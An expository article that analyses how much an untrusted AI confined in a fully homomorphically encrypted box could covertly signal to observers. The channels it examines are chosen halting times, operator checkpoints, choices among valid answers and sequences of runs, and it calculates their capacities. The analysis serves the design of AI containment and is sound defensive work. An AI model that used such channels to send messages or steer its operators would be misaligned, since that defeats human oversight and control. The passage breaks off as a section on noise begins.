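# Halting time, requests for more computation and output length as covert messages from a boxed AI

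## The encrypted box and what an observer can still see

A boxed AI is a program that its operators run in isolation because they do not trust it. They run it because it may solve a problem they cannot, and because some solutions are far easier to check than to find. Mathematical proofs are the standard example. Ideally the operators would receive only the checked solution, since anything else the program communicates might be an attempt to persuade them, mislead them or reach someone else.

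Encryption can hide almost everything that happens inside the box, but people outside may still see when a run stops, whether it asks for more computing time, and how long its output is. A program that can control these features can use them to signal.

Here, the boxed system is the untrusted program. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the run, holds the decryption key and decides what to decrypt. An observer is anyone outside the box who sees some feature of the run. This includes the operator, who is often the most important observer. An observer's view is everything they see of one run.

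### Computing on data that stays encrypted

With ordinary encryption, anyone who wants to compute with data has to decrypt it first. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which Craig Gentry first showed how to construct in 2009, removes that step. Anyone with the public key can compute on encrypted inputs and obtain an encrypted result, without learning the inputs, the result or any intermediate values. Only someone with the secret key can decrypt the result.

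A toy version with small numbers shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, we pick a small number that is odd for 1 and even for 0, then add a random multiple of 101. The bit 1 might become 3 + 57 × 101 = 5,760, and the bit 0 might become 2 + 88 × 101 = 8,890. To decrypt, we divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd or even. The sum of the two encrypted numbers is 14,650, which leaves a remainder of 5, so it is an encryption of 1. Their product is 51,206,400, which leaves 6, so it is an encryption of 0. Adding the encrypted numbers computes the exclusive-or of the hidden bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1), and multiplying them computes their AND, both without using the key.

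Those two operations, with the constant 1, are enough to build any logic circuit. But the small remainders grow with each operation, and decryption fails once they get too large. Gentry solved this by running the decryption procedure itself under encryption, which refreshes the encrypted value. Practical schemes use very large numbers and more elaborate algebra. They also draw fresh randomness for every encryption, so the same bit looks different each time. Their security rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computation.

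Homomorphic encryption can hide a program, such as a boxed AI, as well as data. An interpreter is a program that takes another program's code as input and carries it out step by step. The operator can therefore encrypt the boxed AI's code and feed it to a public interpreter, which anyone may inspect. Running the interpreter homomorphically gives an encryption of whatever the boxed AI would have produced.

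Paul Christiano, then working in cryptography, relied on this step when he proposed such a box for AI in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter objected that a known theorem rules out encrypting source code and having somebody else run it. Christiano replied that the theorem concerns obfuscation, a different task in which the person running the scrambled program can read its outputs. Under FHE that person gets only encrypted outputs, so the theorem does not apply.

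### Christiano's scheme

Christiano imagined an AI that might be hostile but might also be clever enough to design a safe successor. His scheme for using such an AI works for any problem whose solutions a program can check.

1. The operator encrypts the code of the boxed system, together with whatever data it needs, and keeps the secret key away from the machine that will run it.
2. The public interpreter runs the encrypted code. The boxed system writes its proposed answer to an output that is itself encrypted.
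3. After some time the operator ends the run and destroys the boxed system.
4. A simple checking program, also running under encryption, tests the proposed answer. Its verdict is a single encrypted bit.
5. The operator decrypts that bit. If the verdict is no, the operator decrypts nothing more. If it is yes, the operator goes on to the answer.

In the original version, the answer is the code of a second AI that has passed a friendliness test. The operator also runs this second AI under encryption and decrypts only its output. For an ordinary problem, the operator would decrypt the answer directly.

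The encrypted box guarantees that the boxed system's execution has no detectable effect on the rest of the world. Suppose an instrument outside the box could detect whether the hardware was running the boxed system or a harmless program of the same length. Anyone could then break the encryption by taking a ciphertext of one of the two programs, running the public interpreter on it, and using the instrument to identify the program. If the encryption is secure, no feasible instrument can do this. The argument covers any effect, including heat and radio emissions, because the hardware only ever handles ciphertexts.

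Another commenter wondered whether a boxed system that knew its own public key could search for data whose encrypted form would spell out a message. Christiano answered that the encrypted form also depends on random numbers the boxed system never sees, so the system cannot predict its own ciphertexts.

All this depends on the boxed system staying isolated from the secret key. The machine that runs the encrypted program can leak freely, but the machine that encrypts and decrypts must not, because computations with the key can reveal traces of it. Christiano suggested that the very cautious might destroy the key and keep only a restricted version that can decrypt a legitimate output. He thought such a key could be devised, but he did not have one.

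The encryption also has to stay unbroken, which depends on a mathematical assumption that nobody has proved. AI systems have begun to contribute to codebreaking. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, discusses a model's attack on the HAWK signature scheme and its improved attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher. Neither is an attack on FHE. According to *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023), a LessWrong post that builds on Christiano's, some versions of FHE need no such assumption, but they work only on quantum computers.

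Encryption also makes the program much slower. Kun (2024) puts the time for a single logic gate under FHE at about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, compared with about a nanosecond for an unencrypted operation, which makes the encrypted program at least a million times slower. *FHE can't save us* (2024) gives a slowdown of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times and concludes that encrypted boxes will probably not be practical in time to matter. Christiano wrote in a later comment that the cryptography in his post was fine but that he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

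The most important point for signalling is that the guarantee covers only what stays encrypted, and not what the operator decrypts or what the set-up allows to vary in public. The argument with the instrument compared two programs of the same length, but it also needs them to run for the same number of steps and produce ciphertexts of the same size. Otherwise an observer could tell them apart by counting, without breaking the encryption. Kun makes the same point from the programmer's side. An encrypted program must always do as much work as its worst case requires, because finishing early would reveal that the input was easy. This is why Christiano could tell a commenter who imagined Morse code made of pauses that an encrypted computation has no way to pause. But an operator who wants to avoid always running the worst case must somehow learn when the program has finished, and that lets a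 piece of information out of the box.

### Covert channels and side channels

Computer scientists faced this problem long before anyone proposed boxing an AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that someone else owns and the customer does not trust. The service needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data on to its owner.

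Lampson listed ways a service could leak data to its owner. The simplest is to write the data to a file that the owner can read later. If the operating system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, the service can open and close files in a pattern, and the owner's program can recover the pattern by trying to open the same files. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that other programs speed up and slow down. Even the bill can carry information, because the owner must get a copy of it. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that cutting it to zero would take much stronger measures. If the owner pays for the computing resources, the service can also send information through the amount of time it uses, which is very close to what a boxed AI could do by choosing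 when to halt.

Lampson reserved the word "covert" for channels not meant for information transfer, such as the load on the system, and he classed the bill as a legitimate channel. The term is now used more loosely, and here it means any feature not meant for communication that a sender inside the box can vary on purpose to convey something. Some of these are timing channels, which Shmatikov describes in lecture slides on Lampson's paper (*0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*) as conveying information by when something happens rather than by what happens. Halting time is a timing channel, but output length can carry a message even if the output always arrives at the same moment.

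A side channel is a feature that reveals information without anyone inside intending it. For example, the time a chip takes to decrypt a message may depend on the key, and an eavesdropper with a good clock may be able to work out the key from it. The same feature, such as running time, can be a side channel in one program and a covert channel in another, but the two call for different kinds of evidence. An engineer can measure a side channel by testing the actual device. For a covert channel, it is safer to count what the sender could do than to rely on its past behaviour, because the sender may have behaved innocuously so far and may later use the feature to reveal as much as it can.

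In Lampson's setting, a service leaks its customer's secrets to an accomplice. A boxed AI might do that too, but its message could be anything meant to inform someone outside or get them to act, and the recipient could be the operator, who does not want to be an accomplice.

Lampson's remedies still apply. He proposed that the caller determine everything the confined program sends through such channels, and that the operating system enforce this, by slowing the program down if necessary. Running every boxed system to the same fixed budget applies this rule to halting time. Where enforcement is too burdensome, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity and accepting the leakage that remains.

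### Noninterference and the counting rule

The strict standard in this area is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined for multi-user computer systems in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Formally, noninterference holds if, for every possible sequence of commands, the second group sees exactly the same thing whether the system runs the whole sequence or runs it with the first group's commands deleted.

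Noninterference requires that an observer's view of the box be the same whichever program is inside. If V(P) is the view when the box contains program P, then V(P) must equal V(Q) for any two programs P and Q that the operator might have put there. An encrypted run of fixed length meets this standard, as far as an observer with realistic computing power can tell, if nobody decrypts anything from it. But such a run is useless because the operator gets no answer.

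*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) describes the same problem in more familiar systems. A password checker has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection reveals something about the right one. An election has to publish a tally. Since some information must get out, it makes sense to ask how much. For a boxed system, if the sender can produce N views that the observer can tell apart, and there is no noise, one run carries at most log₂ N bits.

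This is because the observer has only the view to go on and can't distinguish two messages that produce the same view. With N possible views, at most N messages can get through, and it takes log₂ N binary digits to single out one of N possibilities. A lamp that is either on or off at the end of the run gives two views, so the limit is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A run that may stop at any one of 1,000 distinguishable moments has a limit of log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, slightly less than ten lamps would give.

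Smith also interprets the rule in terms of guessing. Suppose the sender knows a secret that is equally likely to be any of K values. Before the run, the observer has a 1/K chance of guessing it in one try. After a run with N possible views, that chance is at most N/K. For a secret of 20 binary digits, the observer starts with a chance of one in 1,048,576. One lamp, which gives two possible views, can raise that to one in 524,288. A thousand possible stopping times can raise it to about one in 1,049.

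When some views hardly ever occur, an average weighted by probability gives a smaller leak than a count of all possible views, but it can understate the danger. Smith gives the example of a program that holds a random 32-bit secret, prints it in full if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints the number 1. By Shannon entropy, the usual average measure, the program leaks only about 4.2 of the 32 bits, yet it reveals the whole secret one time in eight. Counting its possible outputs gives a leak of about 29 bits, which reflects the danger much better. The case for counting is stronger still when a sender picks the view deliberately, because the sender then controls how often each view occurs.

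Under the rule, Christiano's scheme has a limit of 1 bit when the problem has exactly one correct answer, however long that answer is. The boxed system can only supply the answer or fail to, so the operator has two possible views. The operator may learn a great deal from the answer, but the boxed system could not choose what it would be. If a thousand answers would pass the check, the operator sees either a failure or one of the thousand, and the limit rises to log₂ 1,001, again about 9.97 bits. Christiano himself noted this weakness, that when a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence the operator by choosing among them.

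When a view has several parts, their possibilities multiply, so their bits add. A run with 1,000 possible stopping times and 8 possible output lengths has at most 8,000 views, or 12.97 bits, with 9.97 from the stopping time and 3 from the length. Noise lowers these figures because the observer will sometimes mistake one view for another, but it does not bring them to zero. Lampson had already noted that a suitable code can send information reliably through any effect, however faint, although the rate may be very low.

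A ten-bit channel is a threat only if the boxed system controls the feature in question, somebody sees it, and sender and observer share a way of reading it. Operators can try to prevent the first two conditions. The third looks like the hardest for a boxed system to meet, since it cannot agree on a code with anyone beforehand. (In Lampson's case this was no obstacle, because the owner could have written the service.) But the operator's own procedure can supply the code if the system can predict how people will react to what they see. For example, if people outside are known to respond to a failed run by building a similar system and giving it more resources, then failing is a way of asking for that. One of the commenters on Christiano's post described this strategy. Another objected that even one bit is too much control if the operators need that bit to come out as 1. How many bits a careful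 operator can safely allow is still disputed.

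## How stopping becomes visible in an encrypted run

Observers can easily see when a program stops on an ordinary computer, because the processor goes idle or turns to other work. A program running under FHE gives no such sign. The machine that carries out the encrypted computation, called the evaluator, cannot detect whether the hidden program has finished, so it keeps running until someone stops it. Observers can learn the stopping time only if the encryption has a flaw or someone with the secret key reveals it. Operators have a strong reason to reveal it, because otherwise they pay for the longest possible run every time.

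### The same work at every step

The evaluator can add and multiply encrypted values but cannot look at them, so it has no way of following an instruction such as "if x is 1, do this, otherwise do that". It gets round the problem by doing both. If c is a hidden bit that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not, the evaluator computes

c × (result if true) + (1 − c) × (result if false)

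One of the two terms is always zero, but the evaluator cannot see which.

A toy interpreter shows what this means for stopping. Its programs have two lines. Its hidden state consists of a bit x, the number of the line to run next, and a halt flag, which is a bit that records whether the program has finished. There are three instructions:

- FLIP changes x from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and moves to the next line.
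- BACK returns to line 1.
- HALT sets the halt flag to 1 and stays on the same line.

Program A consists of FLIP and then HALT, so it halts at step 2. Program B consists of FLIP and then BACK, so it never halts.

Since the evaluator cannot see which instruction is due, it works out the effect of all three at every step. Let f, b and h be hidden bits, where f is 1 if the current instruction is FLIP, b is 1 if it is BACK, and h is 1 if it is HALT. The evaluator then computes the new state as follows:

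- new x = f × (1 − x) + b × x + h × x
- new line = f × (line + 1) + b × 1 + h × line
- new flag = f × flag + b × flag + h × 1

This takes nine multiplications and six additions to combine the results. The evaluator also has to find f, b and h by reading both lines of the program and comparing the hidden line number with each, again in the same way every time. Both programs start on line 1 with x = 0 and the flag at 0.

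| Step | A runs | A's x, line, flag | B runs | B's x, line, flag | Work to combine results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FLIP | 1, 2, 0 | FLIP | 1, 2, 0 | 9 multiplications, 6 additions |
| 2 | HALT | 1, 2, 1 | BACK | 1, 1, 0 | 9 multiplications, 6 additions |
| 3 | HALT | 1, 2, 1 | FLIP | 0, 2, 0 | 9 multiplications, 6 additions |
| 4 | HALT | 1, 2, 1 | BACK | 0, 1, 0 | 9 multiplications, 6 additions |

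Program A finishes at step 2, but the evaluator keeps running it. After a thousand steps, the evaluator has done 9,000 of these multiplications and 6,000 additions, regardless of which program it was running.

Larger interpreters work in the same way. Fletcher, van Dijk and Devadas (2012), in *Towards an Interpreter for Efficient Encrypted Computation*, describe one with only two instructions, subtract and branch, which are enough to write any program. They divide a program into blocks. At every step the server evaluates all the blocks and multiplies each result by a hidden bit, which is 1 only for the block that was due to run. A finished program stays in a special block that only jumps back to itself. Gouert, Mouris and Tsoutsos, in *Juliet*, go further and design a processor for encrypted data, with its own instruction set and assembly language.

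Evaluating every block at every step multiplies the work by the number of blocks. Fletcher and colleagues avoid much of this extra work by arranging the blocks in levels, so that the server evaluates only the blocks that could be due to run next. For a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, this cuts each pass through the main loop from 15 block evaluations to 6. The schedule is public and does not depend on the data, so it reveals nothing about the data. But the server must know the program to make the schedule. A boxed AI's code is encrypted, so the method could speed up the public interpreter but not the boxed system's own program.

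Memory access needs the same treatment, because the boxed system could signal through its choice of memory locations if the evaluator fetched only the one the program needed. One commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* pointed out that touching every location at every step would prevent this, but would slow a program with 500 megabytes of memory by a factor of at least 500 million. More efficient methods exist, but Hamlin, Holmgren and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for RAMs*, still describe hiding the sequence of addresses as a central difficulty.

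### Pauses, branches and giving up

Two people who commented on Christiano's post thought that a boxed AI might signal through the pattern of its computation. One suggested that an observer might be able to follow a program's flow without reading its contents, which would let the AI encode a threatening message in the pattern of its branches. Christiano replied that someone without the secret key learns nothing from watching the run: "You can't even tell if the AI just gave up and is sitting there."

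The other suggestion, Morse code made of pauses, came years later. The commenter mentioned Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that became public in January 2018, so the exchange cannot be older than that. The AI might alternate long and short computations with pauses, or with tight loops that have the same effect. Christiano thought it impossible to give an encrypted computation the ability to pause, and asked how one would even try.

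The toy interpreter supports his claim. On an ordinary machine, a program pauses by having the operating system suspend it for a while. The interpreter has no such instruction. If we added one, the evaluator would have to compute its effect at every step along with those of the other instructions, so using it would save no time. A tight loop doesn't help either, since program B is one and takes exactly as much work as program A.

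Meltdown and Spectre are also a poor comparison, because those attacks work on processors that handle secrets in readable form, whereas the evaluator has only ciphertexts. Some ciphertexts may take slightly longer to multiply than others, but the delay depends on numbers that an observer could see anyway. There is good reason, however, to guard the machine that holds the secret key. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) notes that side-channel attacks on existing cryptographic methods can reveal private keys, results and even the original data.

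Christiano's remark that he no longer endorsed the box comes from this same reply. He mentioned that a newer technique for scrambling programs, indistinguishability obfuscation, would be more natural for the purpose, though even less practical. He did not say that he had found a leak, so his change of mind is little evidence of whether an encrypted program can signal by pausing.

### A scheme that revealed the program's loops

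Doing the same work at every step does not hide when a program stops if the ciphertexts follow a pattern. Lysandre Terrisse set out to build a box with perfect secrecy on a quantum computer and found this problem in the encryption scheme chosen for it.

 

*Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*, a 2024 post, gives the example of a program that returns to its starting state every three steps if its input is 000, and every two steps if its input is 111. Under the flawed scheme, when a state recurred, so did its ciphertext. An observer without the key could therefore learn which input was encrypted by counting the steps until the ciphertext repeated.

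A halted program is a loop of length one. If we ran the toy interpreter under a scheme with this flaw, program A's ciphertext would stop changing after step 2, while program B's would repeat every four steps, so anyone watching could see that A had halted. A boxed system could also send a message without halting, by choosing the length of its loops.

To prevent this, the ciphertext has to keep changing even when the state it hides stays the same. The toy encryption with the secret key 101 allows this, since 5,760 and 14,650 both encrypt the bit 1. Terrisse tried to repair the quantum scheme by updating the key during the run. This works for the Clifford gates, an important family of quantum operations, but they are not enough to run every program. Updating the key cannot make the missing operation, the T gate, safe without extra qubits.

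An ordinary FHE scheme cannot have this flaw if it is secure, because repeating ciphertexts would let an observer tell two encrypted programs apart.

### How the operator brings the stop back

Hiding when a program stops takes a lot of computation, because every run must last as long as the worst case. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2013) call this "a dire fact for many tasks" in *How to Run Turing Machines on Encrypted Data*.

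Suppose each step of an interpreter takes 10,000 logic gates and each gate takes a millisecond, the figure Kun gives for an ordinary processor. A budget of a million steps then takes about 116 days. If the boxed system finishes after 10,000 steps, its answer is ready on the second day, and the evaluator spends the remaining 114 days running steps of a program that has already finished. The operator can't simply set a smaller budget, because no general method can predict how long an arbitrary program will run.

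Fletcher and colleagues show how a program can record whether it has finished. One of their examples is a version of Euclid's algorithm that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by subtracting the smaller from the larger until the two are equal. Starting from 12 and 8, it goes to 4 and 8, then to 4 and 4, and the third pass detects that the numbers are equal. Starting from 12 and 1, it needs twelve passes. In the encrypted version, the loop runs for a fixed and public number of passes. Once the numbers are equal, a hidden flag changes to 1, and later passes don't change the answer. After ten passes, the first pair has produced its answer and the second has not, but only someone with the key can tell whether a run has reached its answer.

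Fletcher and colleagues prove that any test that allows the evaluator to recognise a finished computation by itself would break the encryption, except where the test would save no work. A simple version of the argument uses the toy interpreter. Suppose the codes for HALT and BACK differ in a single bit, which is 0 for HALT and 1 for BACK. To read an encrypted bit, the evaluator can put it in that position on line 2, with FLIP on line 1, and run the program for two steps. The bit is 0 if the test then shows that the program has halted, and 1 otherwise. The evaluator could decrypt anything by repeating this for each bit.

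The original proof applies to ordinary programs whose code is public. The evaluator looks for a change to the encrypted input that alters the running time. It then makes that change take effect only if the bit it wants to read is 1, so the running time reveals the bit. The attack fails only if nearly all inputs take the same time, in which case the user already knows how many steps to ask for and doesn't need to test whether the program has halted.

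So the operator has to use the key. The simplest arrangement is a series of checkpoints, say one a day. At each one, the evaluator sends the operator the encrypted halt flag. The operator decrypts that single bit and tells the evaluator to stop or continue. In the example above, the run ends at the second checkpoint and the operator saves 114 days of computing.

The operator also learns roughly when the program finished, and so does anyone else who can see that the machine has stopped. The boxed system still cannot pause, but it can now choose the day the run ends. If it has its answer on the second day, it can loop until the ninth and then halt. Each checkpoint adds another possible stopping time, and therefore another possible message.

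Cryptographers have also designed variants of FHE that take less time when the hidden computation is short. With these variants, the operator doesn't need to decrypt flags, but the evaluator can learn how long the hidden computation ran by timing it.

### Whether a smaller leak is possible

In the setting Fletcher and colleagues describe, the adversary is the server that does the computing. The user sends it encrypted data and a number of steps, S. The server runs exactly S steps and returns the encrypted state, which the user decrypts to see whether the computation has finished. Apart from what it already knew, the server learns only S, which is an estimate of how many steps the computation needs. According to Fletcher and colleagues, this is the least leakage possible.

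What the server's operator can learn from S depends on how the user chose it. A user who wants the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and knows roughly how large they are, might ask for only as many steps as they require. An operator who knows the user does this can estimate the size of the numbers from S. But if the user always asks for one hour, that choice reveals nothing about the data.

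The paper describes the one-hour strategy for finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, although many searches finish much sooner. A user who gets no answer within the hour concludes that probably no such values exist.

"Least leakage possible" is therefore too strong as a general claim about encrypted computation. It holds for users who insist on getting the final result but do not want to run the worst-case number of steps every time. If they have no upper limit on the running time, they may have to request more steps, which reveals to the server that the first allowance was too small. An operator who fixes the number of steps in advance, and accepts that some runs will end unfinished, reveals nothing to the server about when the program finished.

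The two settings also differ in who is trusted. In the paper, the user owns the data, so nothing the user learns counts as a leak. The operator of a boxed AI also has the key and the right to decrypt, but does not trust the program inside. Even with a fixed budget, decrypting the halt flag at the end gives the operator one bit that the boxed system could have chosen. If the budget runs out in the paper's protocol, the user receives the computation's intermediate state. The operator of a boxed AI should leave that state encrypted, because the boxed system could have written anything there.

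### What decrypting a flag demands of the encryption

The standard security definition for FHE is IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack). The attacker receives the public key and an encrypted bit, and has to guess the bit without seeing any decrypted results. A scheme is secure if no feasible attacker can do noticeably better than chance.

With checkpoints, the evaluator learns a decrypted value, because it holds the encrypted halt flag and the operator's instruction to stop or continue reveals what the flag was. In 2021, Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger security definition for situations like this, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker may also request decryptions of results that it should be able to predict.

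Cheon, Choe and colleagues show in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* that such decryptions can help an attacker. Most fast implementations occasionally decrypt a result wrongly, and these errors can reveal information about the secret key. The paper's attacks recover the whole key, which in the case of a boxed AI would let an attacker decrypt everything in the box. For schemes that compute exactly and have a negligible chance of error, the two definitions are equivalent. An operator who intends to decrypt flags would need a scheme of that kind, even if it ran more slowly.

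The stronger definition covers only decryptions that would come out the same whichever of two messages was hidden, so the flag can still reveal information. However good the encryption is, an observer can tell two programs apart if they raise the flag at different checkpoints, but not if they raise it at the same one.

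## How much information a stopping time can carry

Suppose the budget is T steps and an observer can tell exactly at which step the program halts. It may halt at step 1, at step 2, or at any later step up to T, or it may still be running when the budget runs out. The observer therefore has T + 1 possible views, and by the counting rule one run carries at most

log₂(T + 1) bits.

With a budget of a trillion steps, a stopping time can carry at most about 40 bits. A boxed system could get very close to this limit with a simple technique. If it shares a numbered list of messages with the observer, it only has to count its steps and halt at the number of the message it wants to send. If it spends the first half of the budget deciding what to send, it still has half a trillion stopping times to choose from, so it loses only one bit.

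An operator who looks at the halt flag only at checkpoints sees less, because it makes no visible difference where between two checkpoints the program halts. With n checkpoints, the flag may first show a halt at any of the n or at none of them, so the limit is log₂(n + 1) bits. For a run that lasts a day, this gives:

| The operator looks | Checkpoints | Limit for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 | 1 bit |
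| Every hour | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Every minute | 1,440 | 10.5 bits |
| Every second | 86,400 | 16.4 bits |
| Every millisecond | 86,400,000 | 26.4 bits |

Picking out one letter of the alphabet takes 4.7 bits, so a day of hourly checkpoints can carry slightly less than one letter, and a day of one-second checkpoints can carry three. This limits how many different messages the boxed system could send, but not how important each one could be. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treats a message as a selection from a set of possible messages, whatever they mean. The 25 possible views from a day of hourly checkpoints can select one of 25 letters, or one of 25 long instructions that the observer already has in mind.

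The limit grows slowly because a program can halt only once. A lamp that someone could switch on or off every hour could show any of 2²⁴ patterns in a day, which is 24 bits. A program is like a lamp that starts on and can go off only once, permanently, so it has only 25 patterns. Each additional bit requires twice as many possible stopping times. Going from 10 bits to 11 takes about a thousand more, and going from 39 to 40 takes about 550 billion more.

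The number of distinguishable stopping times is the length of the run divided by the smallest time difference the observer can detect. Doubling the length has the same effect as halving that difference, but in practice the difference can vary far more. Replacing hourly checkpoints with one-second checkpoints adds nearly 12 bits, while adding as much by extending a one-day run would require running it for almost ten years. An operator who wants a smaller leak should therefore look less often before considering shorter runs. The operator should also be careful with logs, because a decrypted entry that gives the exact step of the halt reveals the stopping time to a single step, however rarely the operator looks.

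The speed of the computation also limits the resolution. In the earlier example of an encrypted run, each step took 10 seconds, so the program could halt at 8,640 different times in a day. Even with a perfect clock, an observer could get at most 13.1 bits from such a run. An unencrypted program that runs a billion steps a second completes a trillion in 17 minutes, so the 40-bit figure is much more realistic for a box without encryption.

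### The one-bit estimate

Some computer scientists used to estimate that a program's termination leaks one bit per run, however long the run lasts. The estimate comes from work on tools such as Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, which analyse a program's code before it runs to check whether secret data can affect its public outputs.

These tools ignore whether a program terminates. The standard they enforce, termination-insensitive noninterference, is noninterference with an exception for whatever an observer learns from seeing that a program has got stuck or crashed. A stricter tool would have to prove that every loop that depends on a secret ends, which is difficult, or forbid such loops, which would rule out many useful programs.

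Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008), examined how much information this exception lets through. The one-bit estimate is correct for a batch job, which shows nothing until it has finished. For example, a program might loop forever if the secret is 0, and otherwise finish with the public result 0. The observer either gets the result or never does, so there are only two possible observations.

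The estimate fails once a program can produce output while it runs. The paper's main example prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and compares each number with the secret after printing it. When the two are equal, the program goes into an endless loop, so the last number printed is the secret. All three tools accept programs of this form, because the numbers follow a fixed sequence that does not depend on the secret and the comparison leads only to a loop that prints nothing.

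To measure the speed of this leak, Askarov and colleagues had a FlowCaml program write each number to a shared memory location instead of printing it. A second program checked the location at intervals and treated the first as stuck once the number stopped changing. On a 3 GHz processor, this leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds. They estimated that, at the same rate, leaking a credit card number of about 50 bits would take roughly 18½ days, and leaking a 128-bit encryption key would be infeasible.

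They also proved that no program that meets the standard can do fundamentally better in a single run. After any output, such a program has at most two possible continuations. It can produce one particular next output, or it can go silent for good. If two different outputs were possible, seeing which one came would reveal something about the secret, and the standard forbids that. An observer who watches for at most t outputs therefore has at most t + 1 possible outcomes, because the program may fall silent before any of the t outputs or produce them all. To reveal an N-bit secret with certainty, the program needs a different outcome for each of the 2ᴺ possible values, so

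t ≥ 2ᴺ − 1.

Each extra bit in the secret doubles the number of outputs required. In the paper's terms, the program cannot reliably leak its secret in polynomial time, where time means the number of outputs.

Another theorem covers an observer who stops early and guesses. It gives the same limit as Smith's guessing rule, which here is (t + 1)/2ᴺ, or about one in 2⁸⁸ for a 128-bit key and a trillion outputs.

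The operator's checkpoints are intermediate outputs of this kind. The answer "still running" is the same every time, so the information is in how many times the operator receives it. If the operator looks only once, at the end, the run is a batch job and can convey at most one bit. If the operator looks n times, there are n + 1 possible outcomes, as in the table.

The theorems are much less reassuring to someone boxing an AI than to someone protecting a key. They concern a program that must leak a secret of a given size, and the person protecting a key can make it so long that leaking it would take longer than the age of the universe. A boxed AI that composes its own message can make it short enough to send in the time available. Signalling one of eight options takes seven checkpoints, and a ten-bit message takes 1,023. Askarov and colleagues also assume an observer who knows the program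 and can work out everything it might do, which the operator of a boxed AI usually can't do.

Both theorems also cover only a single run. If a program could run 16 times on the same 128-bit key, and could determine each time which part to send, it could leak the whole key at eight bits per run, with at most 255 outputs in each run.

### Runs one after another

If an operator starts a new run as soon as the last one ends, the boxed system can send another signal by choosing when to halt. It is then more useful to measure the information sent as a rate, in bits per unit of time. Shannon showed how to calculate this rate for telegraphy, where dots, dashes and spaces take different amounts of time to send. For a boxed system, each signal is a whole run, identified by its length.

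Suppose first that a run can last either one or two units of time. Let N(t) be the number of different series of runs that fill exactly t units. The last run in a series took either one unit or two, so

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

There is one way to fill one unit and two ways to fill two, so the counts continue 3, 5, 8, 13. Ten units allow 89 different series, which is 6.5 bits, or 0.65 bits per unit. A hundred units allow about 5.7 × 10²⁰, or 0.69 bits per unit. Shannon defined the capacity C as the limit of this rate as the total time grows.

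To find it directly, suppose N(t) grows like 2^(Ct), where C is the number of bits gained per unit of time. If the allowed durations are t₁, t₂ and so on, the same reasoning about the last run gives

2^(Ct) = 2^(C(t − t₁)) + 2^(C(t − t₂)) + …

Dividing both sides by 2^(Ct) leaves

2^(−Ct₁) + 2^(−Ct₂) + … = 1.

With x = 2^(−C), the equation for durations of one and two units becomes x + x² = 1, so x is about 0.618 and C is about 0.694 bits per unit. If a run can last any whole number of units, the equation is x + x² + x³ + … = 1. The left side adds up to x/(1 − x), so x is ½ and C is exactly 1 bit per unit.

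A simpler argument also shows why the second answer is 1. At the end of each unit of time, the observer sees only whether the run has ended, so no set of whole-number durations can provide more than one choice between two possibilities per unit.

Moskowitz and Miller (1994), in *Simple Timing Channels*, give a short proof of Shannon's formula and correct a flaw in his definition of capacity. If the only durations are 2 and 4 units, for example, no series of runs fills an odd total such as seven, so N(7) is zero and the rate never converges. They instead use the highest value that the rate keeps returning to, which leaves the formula unchanged. They also show that the capacity approaches 1 bit per unit as the longest allowed duration increases. It rises quickly, from 0.879 bits per unit for durations of one to three units to 0.947 for one to four.

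To reach capacity, the sender must use short runs more often than long ones. With durations of one and two units, the best mix is about 62% short runs and 38% long ones. Using both equally often would send one bit every 1.5 units on average, or 0.667 bits per unit, which is only slightly below capacity.

In reality, a run has some minimum length, because the operator needs time to set it up and the program needs time to do anything at all. Moskowitz and Miller cover this case too. If the shortest run takes a units, and the sender can extend it by any multiple of d, the capacity is at most that of a channel with just two durations, a and d. (If a and d are equal, the limit is 1/a.)

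Suppose that each run takes at least an hour. If the operator checks only on the hour, the limit is 1 bit per hour. The two-duration formula gives about 4.4 bits per hour if the operator checks every minute, and about 9.2 if the operator checks every second. Checking 3,600 times as often increases the rate only about ninefold, but that is still far more than an operator would want to leak just to notice a halt a little sooner.

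An example from *Simple Timing Channels* shows why an estimate should include every delay the sender could use. In one database system, a program with access to secrets could make another user's transaction take either four or five milliseconds, which gives a capacity of about 223 bits per second. If the program could lengthen the transaction by any whole number of milliseconds, the capacity would be about 465 bits per second.

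These formulas assume that the observer measures every duration exactly and that any duration can follow any other. Both assumptions nearly hold for a boxed system when the operator reads the halt flag at fixed steps. The formulas also assume that the sender can spread a message over many runs, which is more doubtful. In Christiano's scheme, the operator destroys the boxed system after each run, so it cannot remember what it has already sent. A deterministic program given the same input always halts at the same step, so the observer learns nothing new from repeating the run. To send the next part of a message, the system needs something that differs between runs, such as a new task, a date or notes from an earlier run. The capacity is therefore an upper limit, and many boxed systems would fall well short of it.

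### Noise and queues

So far, we have assumed that the observer can see exactly when each run ends. Someone watching the machine from outside may not be able to, because other work can slow the machine down or delay its results.

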